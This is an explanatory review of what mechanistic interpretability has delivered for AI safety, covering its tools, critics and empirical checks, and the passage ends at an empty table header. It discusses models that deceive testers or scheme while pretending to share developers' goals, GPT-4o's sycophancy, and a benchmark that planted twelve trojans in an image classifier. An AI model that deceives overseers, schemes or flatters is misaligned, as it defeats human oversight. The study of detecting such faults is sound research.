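# What mechanistic interpretability has delivered for AI safety: the track-record critiques and the evidence

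## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what was it meant to do for safety?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal components and how they interact. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, determines the network's rules by adjusting the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model, until its outputs are good enough. Anyone with access to the trained network can follow every arithmetic step but usually cannot say why it gave one answer rather than another. Researchers work backwards from the numbers, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

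Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image-recognition networks, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024). The work spread to language models in 2021, after Olah and others had left to start Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Many of the people who then joined came from outside language-model research. They feared that such models could become an existential danger and hoped that understanding them would reduce that danger.

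### Activations, neurons, features and circuits

A network processes its input in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers called the activation. In the simplest case, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron. Activations hold a great deal of information about what the network is computing, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "lists of raw numbers" that are opaque to a human reader. A feature is a neuron, or a direction across several neurons, that stands for something a person can name. A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform a task.

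Early work on image networks produced some very clear examples. In one network, researchers traced how a neuron detected cars. It drew on wheel-detecting neurons and became active when wheels appeared in the lower part of the picture. In language models, a well-known circuit called the induction head continues repeated patterns. Given the text "A B A B A", it finds an earlier "A" and predicts the "B" that followed it.

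Most neurons, however, responded to several unrelated things. One in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across several neurons instead of a neuron of its own (discussed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025).

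A toy case shows how this works. Take a layer of only three neurons in an imaginary language model, and suppose the model represents four concepts by these directions:

car = (1, 0, 0), night = (0, 1, 0), tree = (0, 0, 1), cat = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

The model reads a sentence about a cat at night. Its activation contains "cat" at strength 5 and "night" at strength 1:

a = 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 1, 4)

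The first neuron has a value of 3 even though the sentence doesn't mention a car. Someone watching only that neuron would see it rise for both cars and cats. Three neurons allow only three directions at right angles to one another, so the fourth concept has to overlap with others, which produces false readings. The arrangement is still useful if few concepts occur in any one input, because clashes are then rare. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and a space with that many dimensions has a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles.

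In 2026 several groups challenged this account. The most outspoken critic is Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, who had worked with Olah on the original InceptionV1 circuits. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its founding examples and that most neurons have one main job with related offshoots. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training. Cammarata did a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range (its "poles") separately, and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones.

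Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

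Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their paper is a companion to Cammarata's, and Cammarata is one of its authors. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), working outside Goodfire, had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as learned features do.

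According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings is currently understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and grants that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. But if the neuron results hold up, the field spent several years building tools to untangle models' internals, which were much less tangled than they looked.

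### Three tools

Three tools come up repeatedly in arguments about the field's record. The activation a = (3, 1, 4) is enough to show how each works.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from an activation. A researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each one (cat or no cat, honest or dishonest), and fits a weight for every neuron, w, plus a constant, b. The probe's output is a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by the sigmoid function σ:

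p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With w = (0.3, 0, 0.4) and b = −1.5, the sum for the toy activation is 0.9 + 0 + 1.6 − 1.5 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the probe's estimate is a 73% chance that the sentence is about a cat. Probes take little compute to train and run, but they show only that information is present in the activation, and the model may not use it.

A steering vector changes behaviour instead of reading it. The researcher averages the activations over inputs that contain a concept, averages them again over inputs that do not, and subtracts:

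v = (mean with the concept) − (mean without it)

a′ = a + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. If sentences about cats average (4, 2, 5) and other sentences average (1, 2, 1), the difference is v = (3, 0, 4). Setting α = −1 turns the toy activation into (0, 1, 0), which removes "cat" and leaves "night", and the probe's reading falls from 0.73 to 0.18. Setting α = 0.5 gives (4.5, 1, 6), which represents "cat" more strongly than the original activation did. Because steering changes the activation, it can show that a direction affects what the model does, but not which components computed that direction or what later layers do with it.

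Both of these tools need someone to choose the concept in advance. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to do without that. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features out of a large dictionary that it learns for itself. An encoder turns the activation into feature strengths f, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(W a + b)

â = D f + c

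Here W and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimises a loss with two parts, the error in the rebuilt activation and a penalty on the total strength of the features in use:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

Suppose the dictionary contains the four toy directions, the constants are zero, and the encoder computes −1 for car, 1 for night, −2 for tree and 5 for cat. After ReLU the strengths are 0, 1, 0 and 5, and the decoder rebuilds (3, 1, 4) exactly. Strengths of 3 for car, 1 for night, 4 for tree and 0 for cat would also rebuild it exactly, so the reconstruction error is zero either way. Training favours the first description because its strengths add up to 6 rather than 8, which makes the penalty smaller. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

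The case for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rested on a comparison in a small one-layer language model that Anthropic studied in 2023. A human rater scored the model's neurons and SAE features for interpretability, up to a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, and the median feature scored 12. By 2024 Anthropic had extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. But SAE features are unlabeled, so a person or another model has to guess what each one means from the inputs that activate it. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the method assumes that concepts are linear directions and occur sparsely, and that checking whether a feature causes anything in the model takes substantial resources.

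### What the work was meant to deliver

The most public statement of the field's promise is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The Urgency of Interpretability* set the goal of an "MRI for AI", a scan of a model's internals with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie, seek power or yield to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its restrictions). Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei bet strongly that a scan that was sophisticated and reliable even on very advanced systems was five to ten years away.

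For safety, the most important promise of mechanistic interpretability is that it could help detect deception that doesn't show in a model's behaviour. A model that is good at deceiving its testers will pass their tests. Amodei compared behavioural testing for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which is not useless but is unreliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it has been a partial way around this problem, but it may be becoming less useful. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

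Amodei also wanted scans to become a regular part of auditing models before release, and expected formal tests of this kind to be central to decisions about the most capable models. Developers would also use scans for debugging. They would diagnose a fault, retrain the model and scan it again to see whether the retraining had worked.

Verification is the hardest of the promises to keep. Amodei hoped that looking inside models would let developers set bounds on possible errors and perhaps block all jailbreaks systematically. An investigator can show that a model sometimes deceives with one good example, but showing that it never will requires accounting for every part of the model that could produce deception, including the parts nobody has found yet. Amodei guessed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million features would cover about 3% of them. A scan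 with that coverage can find a problem, but finding none is very weak evidence that the model has none.

The essay is both a scientific forecast and a statement of a company's ambitions, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. After describing the features and circuits that researchers had found, he asked "So what?" and acknowledged a gap between the theory and its practical value.

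### Why a tool needs a baseline

Judging whether a tool has closed that gap requires comparing it with the alternatives. A baseline is the simplest or most common method for a task, used as a comparison for new methods. Suppose an SAE-based monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful conversations, while a second language model reading the same transcripts catches 95 at the same false-alarm rate and a lower cost. The SAE-based monitor works but adds nothing over this baseline. A tool is competitive if it does at least as well as the best available alternative, at comparable cost, on a task that somebody needs done.

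Baselines also guard against false findings. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that, without careful experimental design, many early methods for probing language models seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from trained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of social emotion using the standard analysis. The paper cites similar results in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A convincing explanation of a feature is therefore weak evidence until researchers have checked that the same method doesn't produce one for an untrained network.

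### Which results count as mechanistic

People who agree about every experiment can still disagree about the field's record, because they credit different results to it. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical use requires a causal account of how components inside the model turn input into output. Some researchers want that account to cover the complete path from input to output. Even the usual account of induction heads falls short of this, because it leaves out how the model recognises the repeated pattern. The broad technical use covers any study of a model's activations or weights. The other two uses are cultural. One covers any research from the community that formed around Olah's work, and the other covers all interpretability research.

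The definition of mechanistic interpretability affects how a linear probe for lying counts in the field's record. The probe detects a pattern that accompanies lying but doesn't explain how the model produces the lie. Under the narrow technical definition, it is therefore a rival method, and any result where it outperforms a sparse autoencoder counts against the field. The broad definition includes the probe among the field's own products, so the same result counts as a success.

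Researchers have drifted towards the broad reading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's use for safety, covers probes, steering and monitoring as well as circuits. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a programme, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that openly includes much non-mechanistic work. Some of the newest tools are hard to classify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder translates an activation into a written description. It reads the model's internals directly but does not explain the circuits that produced them.

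## Who says the field has failed to deliver, and what exactly do they claim?

The best-known critics of mechanistic interpretability have worked in or near the field. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT when he began publishing his criticisms, later helped Sharkey and colleagues write a review of the field's open problems. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie taught interpretability to newcomers. Ryan Greenblatt had helped develop a method for testing explanations of circuits. Dan Hendrycks works on a rival approach, representation engineering, which finds and manipulates directions for whole concepts. All four think the results have been disappointing, but their claims differ, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

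### Casper's four charges

Casper began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of blog posts, in February 2023. He started from the premise that safety researchers want interpretability so that they can find faults in AI systems when the stakes are high. An engineer with that job would judge every tool by its results and give no extra credit for difficulty or elegance. Casper concluded that mechanistic interpretability had not produced competitive tools by that standard. He criticized the research for cherry-picked results, toy tasks, poor scalability and a lack of useful applications.

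Cherry-picking is a problem because a large network contains so many neurons and possible subnetworks that some will look meaningful by luck. If one subnetwork in a thousand looked like a circuit by chance, a search through 100,000 would turn up about 100. Researchers who present the best few without correcting for the size of the search can't tell whether their findings are coincidences. Casper also pointed to Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), who got networks to perform tasks just by deleting the parameters that didn't help. A subnetwork that performs a task in isolation may therefore be a product of the search, and the full network may do the task some other way.

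The toy-task criticism is that researchers mostly studied problems a person could solve with a short program, whereas engineers use neural networks for problems nobody can program by hand. The work also scaled badly because experts had to think up each hypothesis about a circuit themselves. Casper argued that automating this step was the only kind of mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise. One reader replied that full automation was too strict a requirement, and that it would be enough for human labour to grow far more slowly than the network.

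Casper's last charge was that some people judge circuits research by a lower standard than other work. He asked readers to imagine that researchers studying circuits had rediscovered trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off), found hundreds of understandable ways to fool a model, and debugged another model well enough to greatly reduce its errors in a high-stakes setting. He argued that anyone amazed by this would be applying that lower standard, because researchers using other methods had already done all three.

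Casper proposed benchmarks as a remedy. In an interview with Filan (2023), he discussed one he had helped create, which tests whether interpretability tools can find trojans. He praised several circuit papers for their thoroughness and did not want exploratory research to stop, but he objected that it took up most of the effort. Three of the charges concern how researchers worked, and better experiments could answer them. The charge that the research had produced nothing competitive concerns results, and it is the one later critics took up.

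### Segerie's case against the safety uses

In August 2023 Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had listed 20 ways in which interpretability might make AI safer, and Segerie disagreed with most of them. The general premise was that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". The main uses fared as follows:

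- **Predicting future systems.** Nanda's example was the induction head, which forms suddenly during training. Segerie replied that researchers could see the jump in ability by measuring the model's error and asking it to copy random text. Looking inside only showed that the heads appeared at the same time.
- **Auditing for deception.** A model that would seize power if it got the chance need not have any such plan while auditors are looking. Segerie took this argument from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who compared such a model to a factory robot that has no plan for what to do in a jungle.
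- **Enumerative safety.** The idea is to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. Segerie was most confident in rejecting this. A feature for guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun. A model's awareness of its own situation may consist of features for the date, the place and the user's needs, which a good assistant requires anyway.
- **Reverse engineering.** A full translation of GPT-4 into readable code would be dangerous, because people could easily improve it. A looser description might reveal no more than ordinary tests of the model's abilities.
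- **Microscope AI.** Here people would learn new facts from a model's internals without deploying it. Researchers who had examined the chess program AlphaZero found only concepts that an existing chess engine already contained.

Segerie also argued that interpretability work could do harm, because the discovery of induction heads had already helped engineers design better architectures and partial explanations could give developers a false sense of control. He thought that reading the reasoning models write out was a more promising way to catch dangerous plans.

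Most of these arguments are stronger against using interpretability to prove that a model is safe than against using it to find a fault. Even if harmless features can combine into something dangerous, checking features one at a time might still catch a particular lie.

Segerie later reviewed the post claim by claim and gave each a confidence range. Two claims about what the field could do were among those that stayed above 90%: that interpretability was not a good predictor of future systems, and that reverse engineering had made little progress. The general premise got only 30–70%, although Segerie still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat classical methods at a practical task on a realistic model. Segerie no longer considered auditing for deception "out of reach", but thought it was much simpler without interpretability. Segerie had the least confidence in the claims about harm,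 giving 10–30% to the worry that successful safety work would boost capabilities and less than 10% to the claim that useful results would be too dangerous to publish.

Sparse autoencoders had worked better than Segerie expected, but they didn't make enumerative safety viable. Segerie expected that if an auditor trained one on the activations of a sleeper agent (a model with a trojan), using only text without the trigger, no feature for the deception would appear.

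### How much does an explanation have to explain?

Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, turned the dispute into one about a number. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued the sceptical side in a written debate in December 2023. Nanda defended the field, and Oliver Habryka moderated. Greenblatt's measure was the share of a model's performance that an explanation reproduces:

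share explained = (L_crude − L_explanation) / (L_crude − L_model)

Each L is a loss, the average error in predicting text. L_model is the real model's loss, L_explanation is the loss of a program that does only what the explanation describes, and L_crude is the loss of a very simple predictor, such as one that guesses words by how common they are.

If the crude predictor has a loss of 7.0, a new model 2.0 and the explanation 2.1, the explanation achieves 4.9 of the model's 5.0-point reduction in loss, or 98%. But an older, weaker model with a loss of 2.1 would also score 98%. The explanation could therefore omit everything the new model can do that the old one couldn't, and new dangers are most likely to come from those abilities. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below 98% would perform no better than GPT-3.5, and concluded that a useful explanation needed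 to score about 99%.

The results at the time fell far short of that, even for single components. Nanda's best example was an attention head (a component that moves information between words) that stops GPT-2 Small from repeating words wrongly. Nanda's students could account for 77% of the head's effect on the loss, but only 30–40% with a more specific explanation. The sceptics estimated that the usual account of induction heads explained 10–20%.

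Nanda called the argument compelling but didn't accept the 99% threshold. The differences that matter for safety may lie in a few places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails, and researchers could study those directly. Replacing part of a network also disturbs the rest of it, so the measurement itself may cause some of the unexplained loss. Nanda agreed that current work was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability, and that listing every feature to prove a model safe might require 99.9%. Explaining one refusal therefore requires a far lower threshold than certifying a whole model.

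Greenblatt doubted that even a complete explanation could rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. Pieces that are understandable individually might still interact in unforeseen ways. Greenblatt thought mechanistic evidence was unlikely to lower the odds of scheming more than tenfold. A tenfold reduction would lower a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) to about 2.4% (odds of 1 to 40).

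Habryka suggested a more modest use, in which auditors could ask a model innocuous questions and watch for activity in neurons associated with murder or deception. The sceptical reply was that a linear probe would do this more easily. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, but would trust a feature from a sparse autoencoder somewhat more.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied with a case where a probe might not be enough. A model might represent both "this is true" and "people believe this". If the two agree on every example that people can label, a probe trained on those labels may pick up either one. Someone who knows which other features feed into each might be able to tell them apart, for instance because only one depends on features for social reasoning. This is a specific, testable reason to expect mechanistic knowledge to work better than a simpler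 tool.

Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, questioned whether sparse autoencoders explain the model at all. A network might draw animals using 50 variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. An autoencoder might still find separate features for "giraffe" and "elephant" because those animals recur in the data, even though the drawing part of the network has no use for either concept. Marks and colleagues had randomised the weights of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and found that the autoencoder's features looked much worse, with the best of them responding only to single words. That suggests the trained model's features reflect more than patterns in the data, but not that the model computes with them.

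Greenblatt still considered the field a reasonable bet for some resources. He was willing to support methods that weren't yet competitive, provided researchers eventually compared them with the alternatives.

### Casper's predictions and tiers

On 5 May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. The paper came out later that month and applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. The table paraphrases the predictions, and their full wording is on the Manifold prediction market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

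| Prediction | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Retraining through the features beats standard low-cost methods | 20% | No |
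| Running the model through the autoencoder removes abilities absent from the autoencoder's training data | 20% | No |
| Detecting abnormal inputs without examples of them | 15% | No |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in the training data | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits, not ones chosen because they looked easy | 5% | No |

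Casper scored the paper by adding 1 − p for each prediction that came true and subtracting p for each that didn't, where p is that prediction's probability. The three successes add 0.26 and the seven failures subtract 1.00, which gives −0.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

The score is weaker evidence than it seems. Casper's probabilities add up to 3.74 expected successes, and three occurred. If the predictions were independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about one. Which predictions came true is more informative, because all three were demonstrations and none required beating another method. A reader objected that Anthropic's result was still important because it showed that the technique worked on a much larger model.

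Traders in the Manifold market bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved "no", but eight was a high bar, so some of the remaining seven may have happened.

Casper also suspected "safety washing", in which a company presents research as safety work mainly to improve its image. A policy paper from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had claimed that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being black boxes. Readers replied that the firm was to blame for this false claim, since Anthropic's researchers had openly said that much remained to be done. Casper called their objection basically fair but thought broad claims in Anthropic's papers had contributed to the misunderstanding.

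Later in 2024 Casper sorted interpretability work into five tiers of rigour. The lowest is "pontification", in which researchers simply assert an interpretation. The second is basic science, in which they use the interpretation to make a prediction and confirm it. In the third, they demonstrate useful tasks under easy or hand-picked conditions. The fourth is useful engineering, which requires a tool to do a useful job better than other methods, or to do one that they can't. The highest is net safety benefit, which requires the tool to reduce risk more than it advances capabilities.

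Casper placed most of the good recent work in the middle tier, including a study in which Marks and colleagues (2024) removed a known gender bias from a small model without needing labels that separated gender from the intended signal. He thought researchers had barely reached useful engineering, and gave one example of work that had. Schut and colleagues (2023) analysed AlphaZero's internals, extracted chess concepts that were new to skilled players, and helped the players learn them. Casper called this perhaps the most impressive interpretability research to date, because it might have been hard to do any other way.

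Segerie's review accepted the chess result as an amendment to what Segerie had written about microscope AI. Segerie still considered the result closer to a detailed study of the program's behaviour, guided by its internals, and expected future general-purpose models to teach such concepts directly.

By this time Casper was becoming more hopeful. Another prediction market gave a 63% chance that sparse autoencoders or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year, and he thought that was too low. He put no work in the top tier.

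### "Roughly nonexistent"

Hendrycks and Hiscott made the harshest overall judgement in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in May 2025, a month after Amodei promised an "MRI for AI" in his essay. They offered three arguments.

Their argument from complexity is that AI models, like weather systems, have huge numbers of parts with many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast by tracking molecules, so AI researchers should also study higher-level patterns. The argument from compression is that any explanation short enough for a person to understand has to leave things out. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in about a paragraph. If a paragraph captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that behaved the same way. Short explanations will also tend to omit the rare cases where risks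 often arise.

Their third argument is about the field's track record. They went through five lines of work, from pictures of what activates a neuron to sparse autoencoders, and found that none had "stood the test of time". They called the returns "roughly nonexistent" and concluded that the field should get fewer resources.

The compression argument counts against a short explanation of a whole model, but there could still be a short explanation of one behaviour, such as why a model refused a particular request. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the argument from complexity by pointing out that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, which should be harder to understand than neural networks because people built the networks and can inspect them completely. The list of failures also includes saliency maps, which highlight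 the parts of an input that mattered most to a decision. Saliency maps don't count as "mechanistic" under the narrow definition because they don't explain the components between the input and the decision.

Two published versions of the article differ on a central piece of evidence. In the newsletter version, Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability. In the version on the AI Frontiers website, DeepMind researchers were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, "their leading approach" to the field. The website's wording fits the later record better, because DeepMind still had a mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025. That month, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's move over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems.

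Nanda's own expectations had changed in the same direction. In July 2025 he told podcast host Wiblin that he had moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

### Nothing useful, nothing competitive, or nothing that makes AI safer?

The claim that the field hasn't delivered is false if taken literally to mean that it has produced nothing useful. The chess study is enough to refute it, and Potts gives other counterexamples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus found what was then the best image classifier on a standard test by using a method for tracing a network's decisions, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for some language models.

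A narrower complaint is that mechanistic tools have never been competitive. One fair comparison would refute it if researchers chose a practical task in advance, put as much effort into the rival methods as into their own, and matched or beat them. The chess study is a promising candidate, but Casper's view that other methods would have struggled is not based on a comparison. One such result would not refute the weaker claim that mechanistic tools usually lose, so settling that claim requires a count of wins and losses across many tasks.

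The hardest claim to test is that the work has not helped safety more than it has helped capabilities. The same evidence can count against one claim and support another. Potts counts the designs inspired by induction heads as a success, while Segerie's original post listed them as a harm. Potts largely concedes the point about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the training and the instructions given to the model.

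Good evidence against this last claim would be a case where a mechanistic tool exposed a serious fault that other tests had missed, and the developer changed the model or its release as a result. Even then, someone would have to weigh that benefit against whatever the same research added to capabilities, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Casper expects the balance to favour safety, because removing an ability by editing a model's internals should be easier than adding one. But he has little confidence that AI companies would use the tools only for safety, and he doubts that outsiders could check.

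## Did the older tools hold up when they were checked?

Three of the five lines of work that Hendrycks and Hiscott listed as failures are older tools: synthetic pictures of what a neuron responds to, saliency maps, and labels for single neurons in the language model BERT. Researchers published the main tests between 2018 and 2021, on networks far smaller than today's leading models. The results can't settle how well current tools work, but they still matter because they show what went wrong when researchers trusted explanations that looked right, and because critics cite them against the whole field.

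### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation produces an artificial picture of what a neuron responds to. A program starts with a random image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase that activation, and repeats. The result tends to look like noise, so researchers add rules that favour smoother, more natural images. The technique dates from 2009, and Olah and colleagues published the best-known version in 2017.

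Supporters of feature visualization claimed that its generated pictures show more precisely than photographs what a neuron responds to. If a photograph of a dog activates a neuron, the cause could be the ears, the fur or the grass behind the dog. A picture built from scratch to activate the neuron should contain only the features that cause the response.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict a network's behaviour. The study used feature maps from InceptionV1, the image network in which Olah's group studied circuits. A feature map is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it least, then chose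 which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

Participants chose correctly 82% of the time when guided by synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. When guided by ordinary photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better.

That experiment had ten participants. A second one, with 23, found a wider gap, 72% against 91%. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Accuracy was about the same for feature maps chosen for clarity as for ones chosen at random, which is some evidence against the suspicion that published examples were unusually easy to understand.

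The design favoured photographs in one respect, because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice because people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. They didn't test feature visualisations and photographs together, although Olah and colleagues had suggested that the combination might work best. Feature visualisations did give people information, but on this task they helped less than photographs found by a simple search.

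### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of one input that mattered most to a model's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score S for a category would change if each pixel x changed slightly:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Gradient maps are often noisy, so researchers developed variants that look cleaner. One multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel. Another, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative values as it works back through the network from the output.

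In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map reflects what a model has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back toward the input. The plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, barely changed even when the whole network was random.

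"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but which had no real connection to the images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant. An edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without access to the model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

A model with two input pixels shows how a map can persist after everything the model learned is lost. Let S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the first pixel, x₁, is black (0) and the second, x₂, is white (1).

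| | Trained weights (0.5, 2) | Random weights (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.5, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Gradient × pixel value | (0, 2) | (0, −1) |

The gradient map now gives the black pixel the most importance, while the multiplied map still highlights only the white pixel. The white pixel's value has changed sign, but a display that shows only the size of each value would hide that. For a white digit on a black background, a multiplied map displayed this way traces the digit whatever the model has learned.

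Later work narrowed these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the test itself. In its experiment, each image contained a shape and a digit, and one model learned to name the shape while another learned to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed in this set-up, because their maps highlighted the object that determined the answer and differed from those of a random network.

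Hendrycks and Hiscott write in AI Frontiers that saliency maps in general barely change when a model's layers are randomised. That is true of only some methods, and even for those it depends on the task. A map that does change passes this randomisation test, but it could still be wrong, because the test shows only that the map depends on the model.

### Neuron labels in BERT

To label a neuron in a language model, a researcher typically runs a large collection of sentences through the model, picks out the ones that activate the neuron most, and looks for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with four collections containing 624,712 sentences in total. One neuron in the final layer, number 221, gave a different answer for each of three collections:

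- In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
- In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date.
- In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

Any one of these collections would have supported a confident label. The researchers then checked how common the problem was. Annotators read sentences in sets of ten without knowing whether a set had strongly activated a neuron or direction, or was a random sample. Two annotators agreed that 80% of the sets from neurons had a pattern, compared with only 14% of the random samples. But they also agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the sets from random directions in the model's activations, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

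Bolukbasi and colleagues propose a mostly geometric explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction are therefore likely to come from the same cluster and resemble one another. The pattern in a neuron's top sentences is real, but it comes from the cluster rather than the neuron. Annotators also differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns.

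Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets, but the top examples from one dataset are a poor way to identify them. The researchers looked for words that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.9% that showed it in all four datasets.

This complicates the feature visualisation result, because the photographs that beat the synthetic pictures were also top examples from a single dataset, and the test photographs came from the same dataset. A label could have scored well even if it would have failed on other images.

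### Finding planted faults

Unlike these tests, the trojan benchmark that Casper discussed with Filan tested whether a tool could find a fault in a model. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) took ResNet50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, and trained it further on data containing 12 trojans.

The researchers planted twelve backdoors in an image classifier by altering its training data. For four of them, they pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. For another four, they repainted one in every 3,000 whole images in a particular style. For the last four, they used an object detector to find photographs that already contained a certain object, such as a fork, and changed only the label. The classifier's accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

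| Type of trojan | Example | How often the trigger worked | Had any tool helped people find this type by 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
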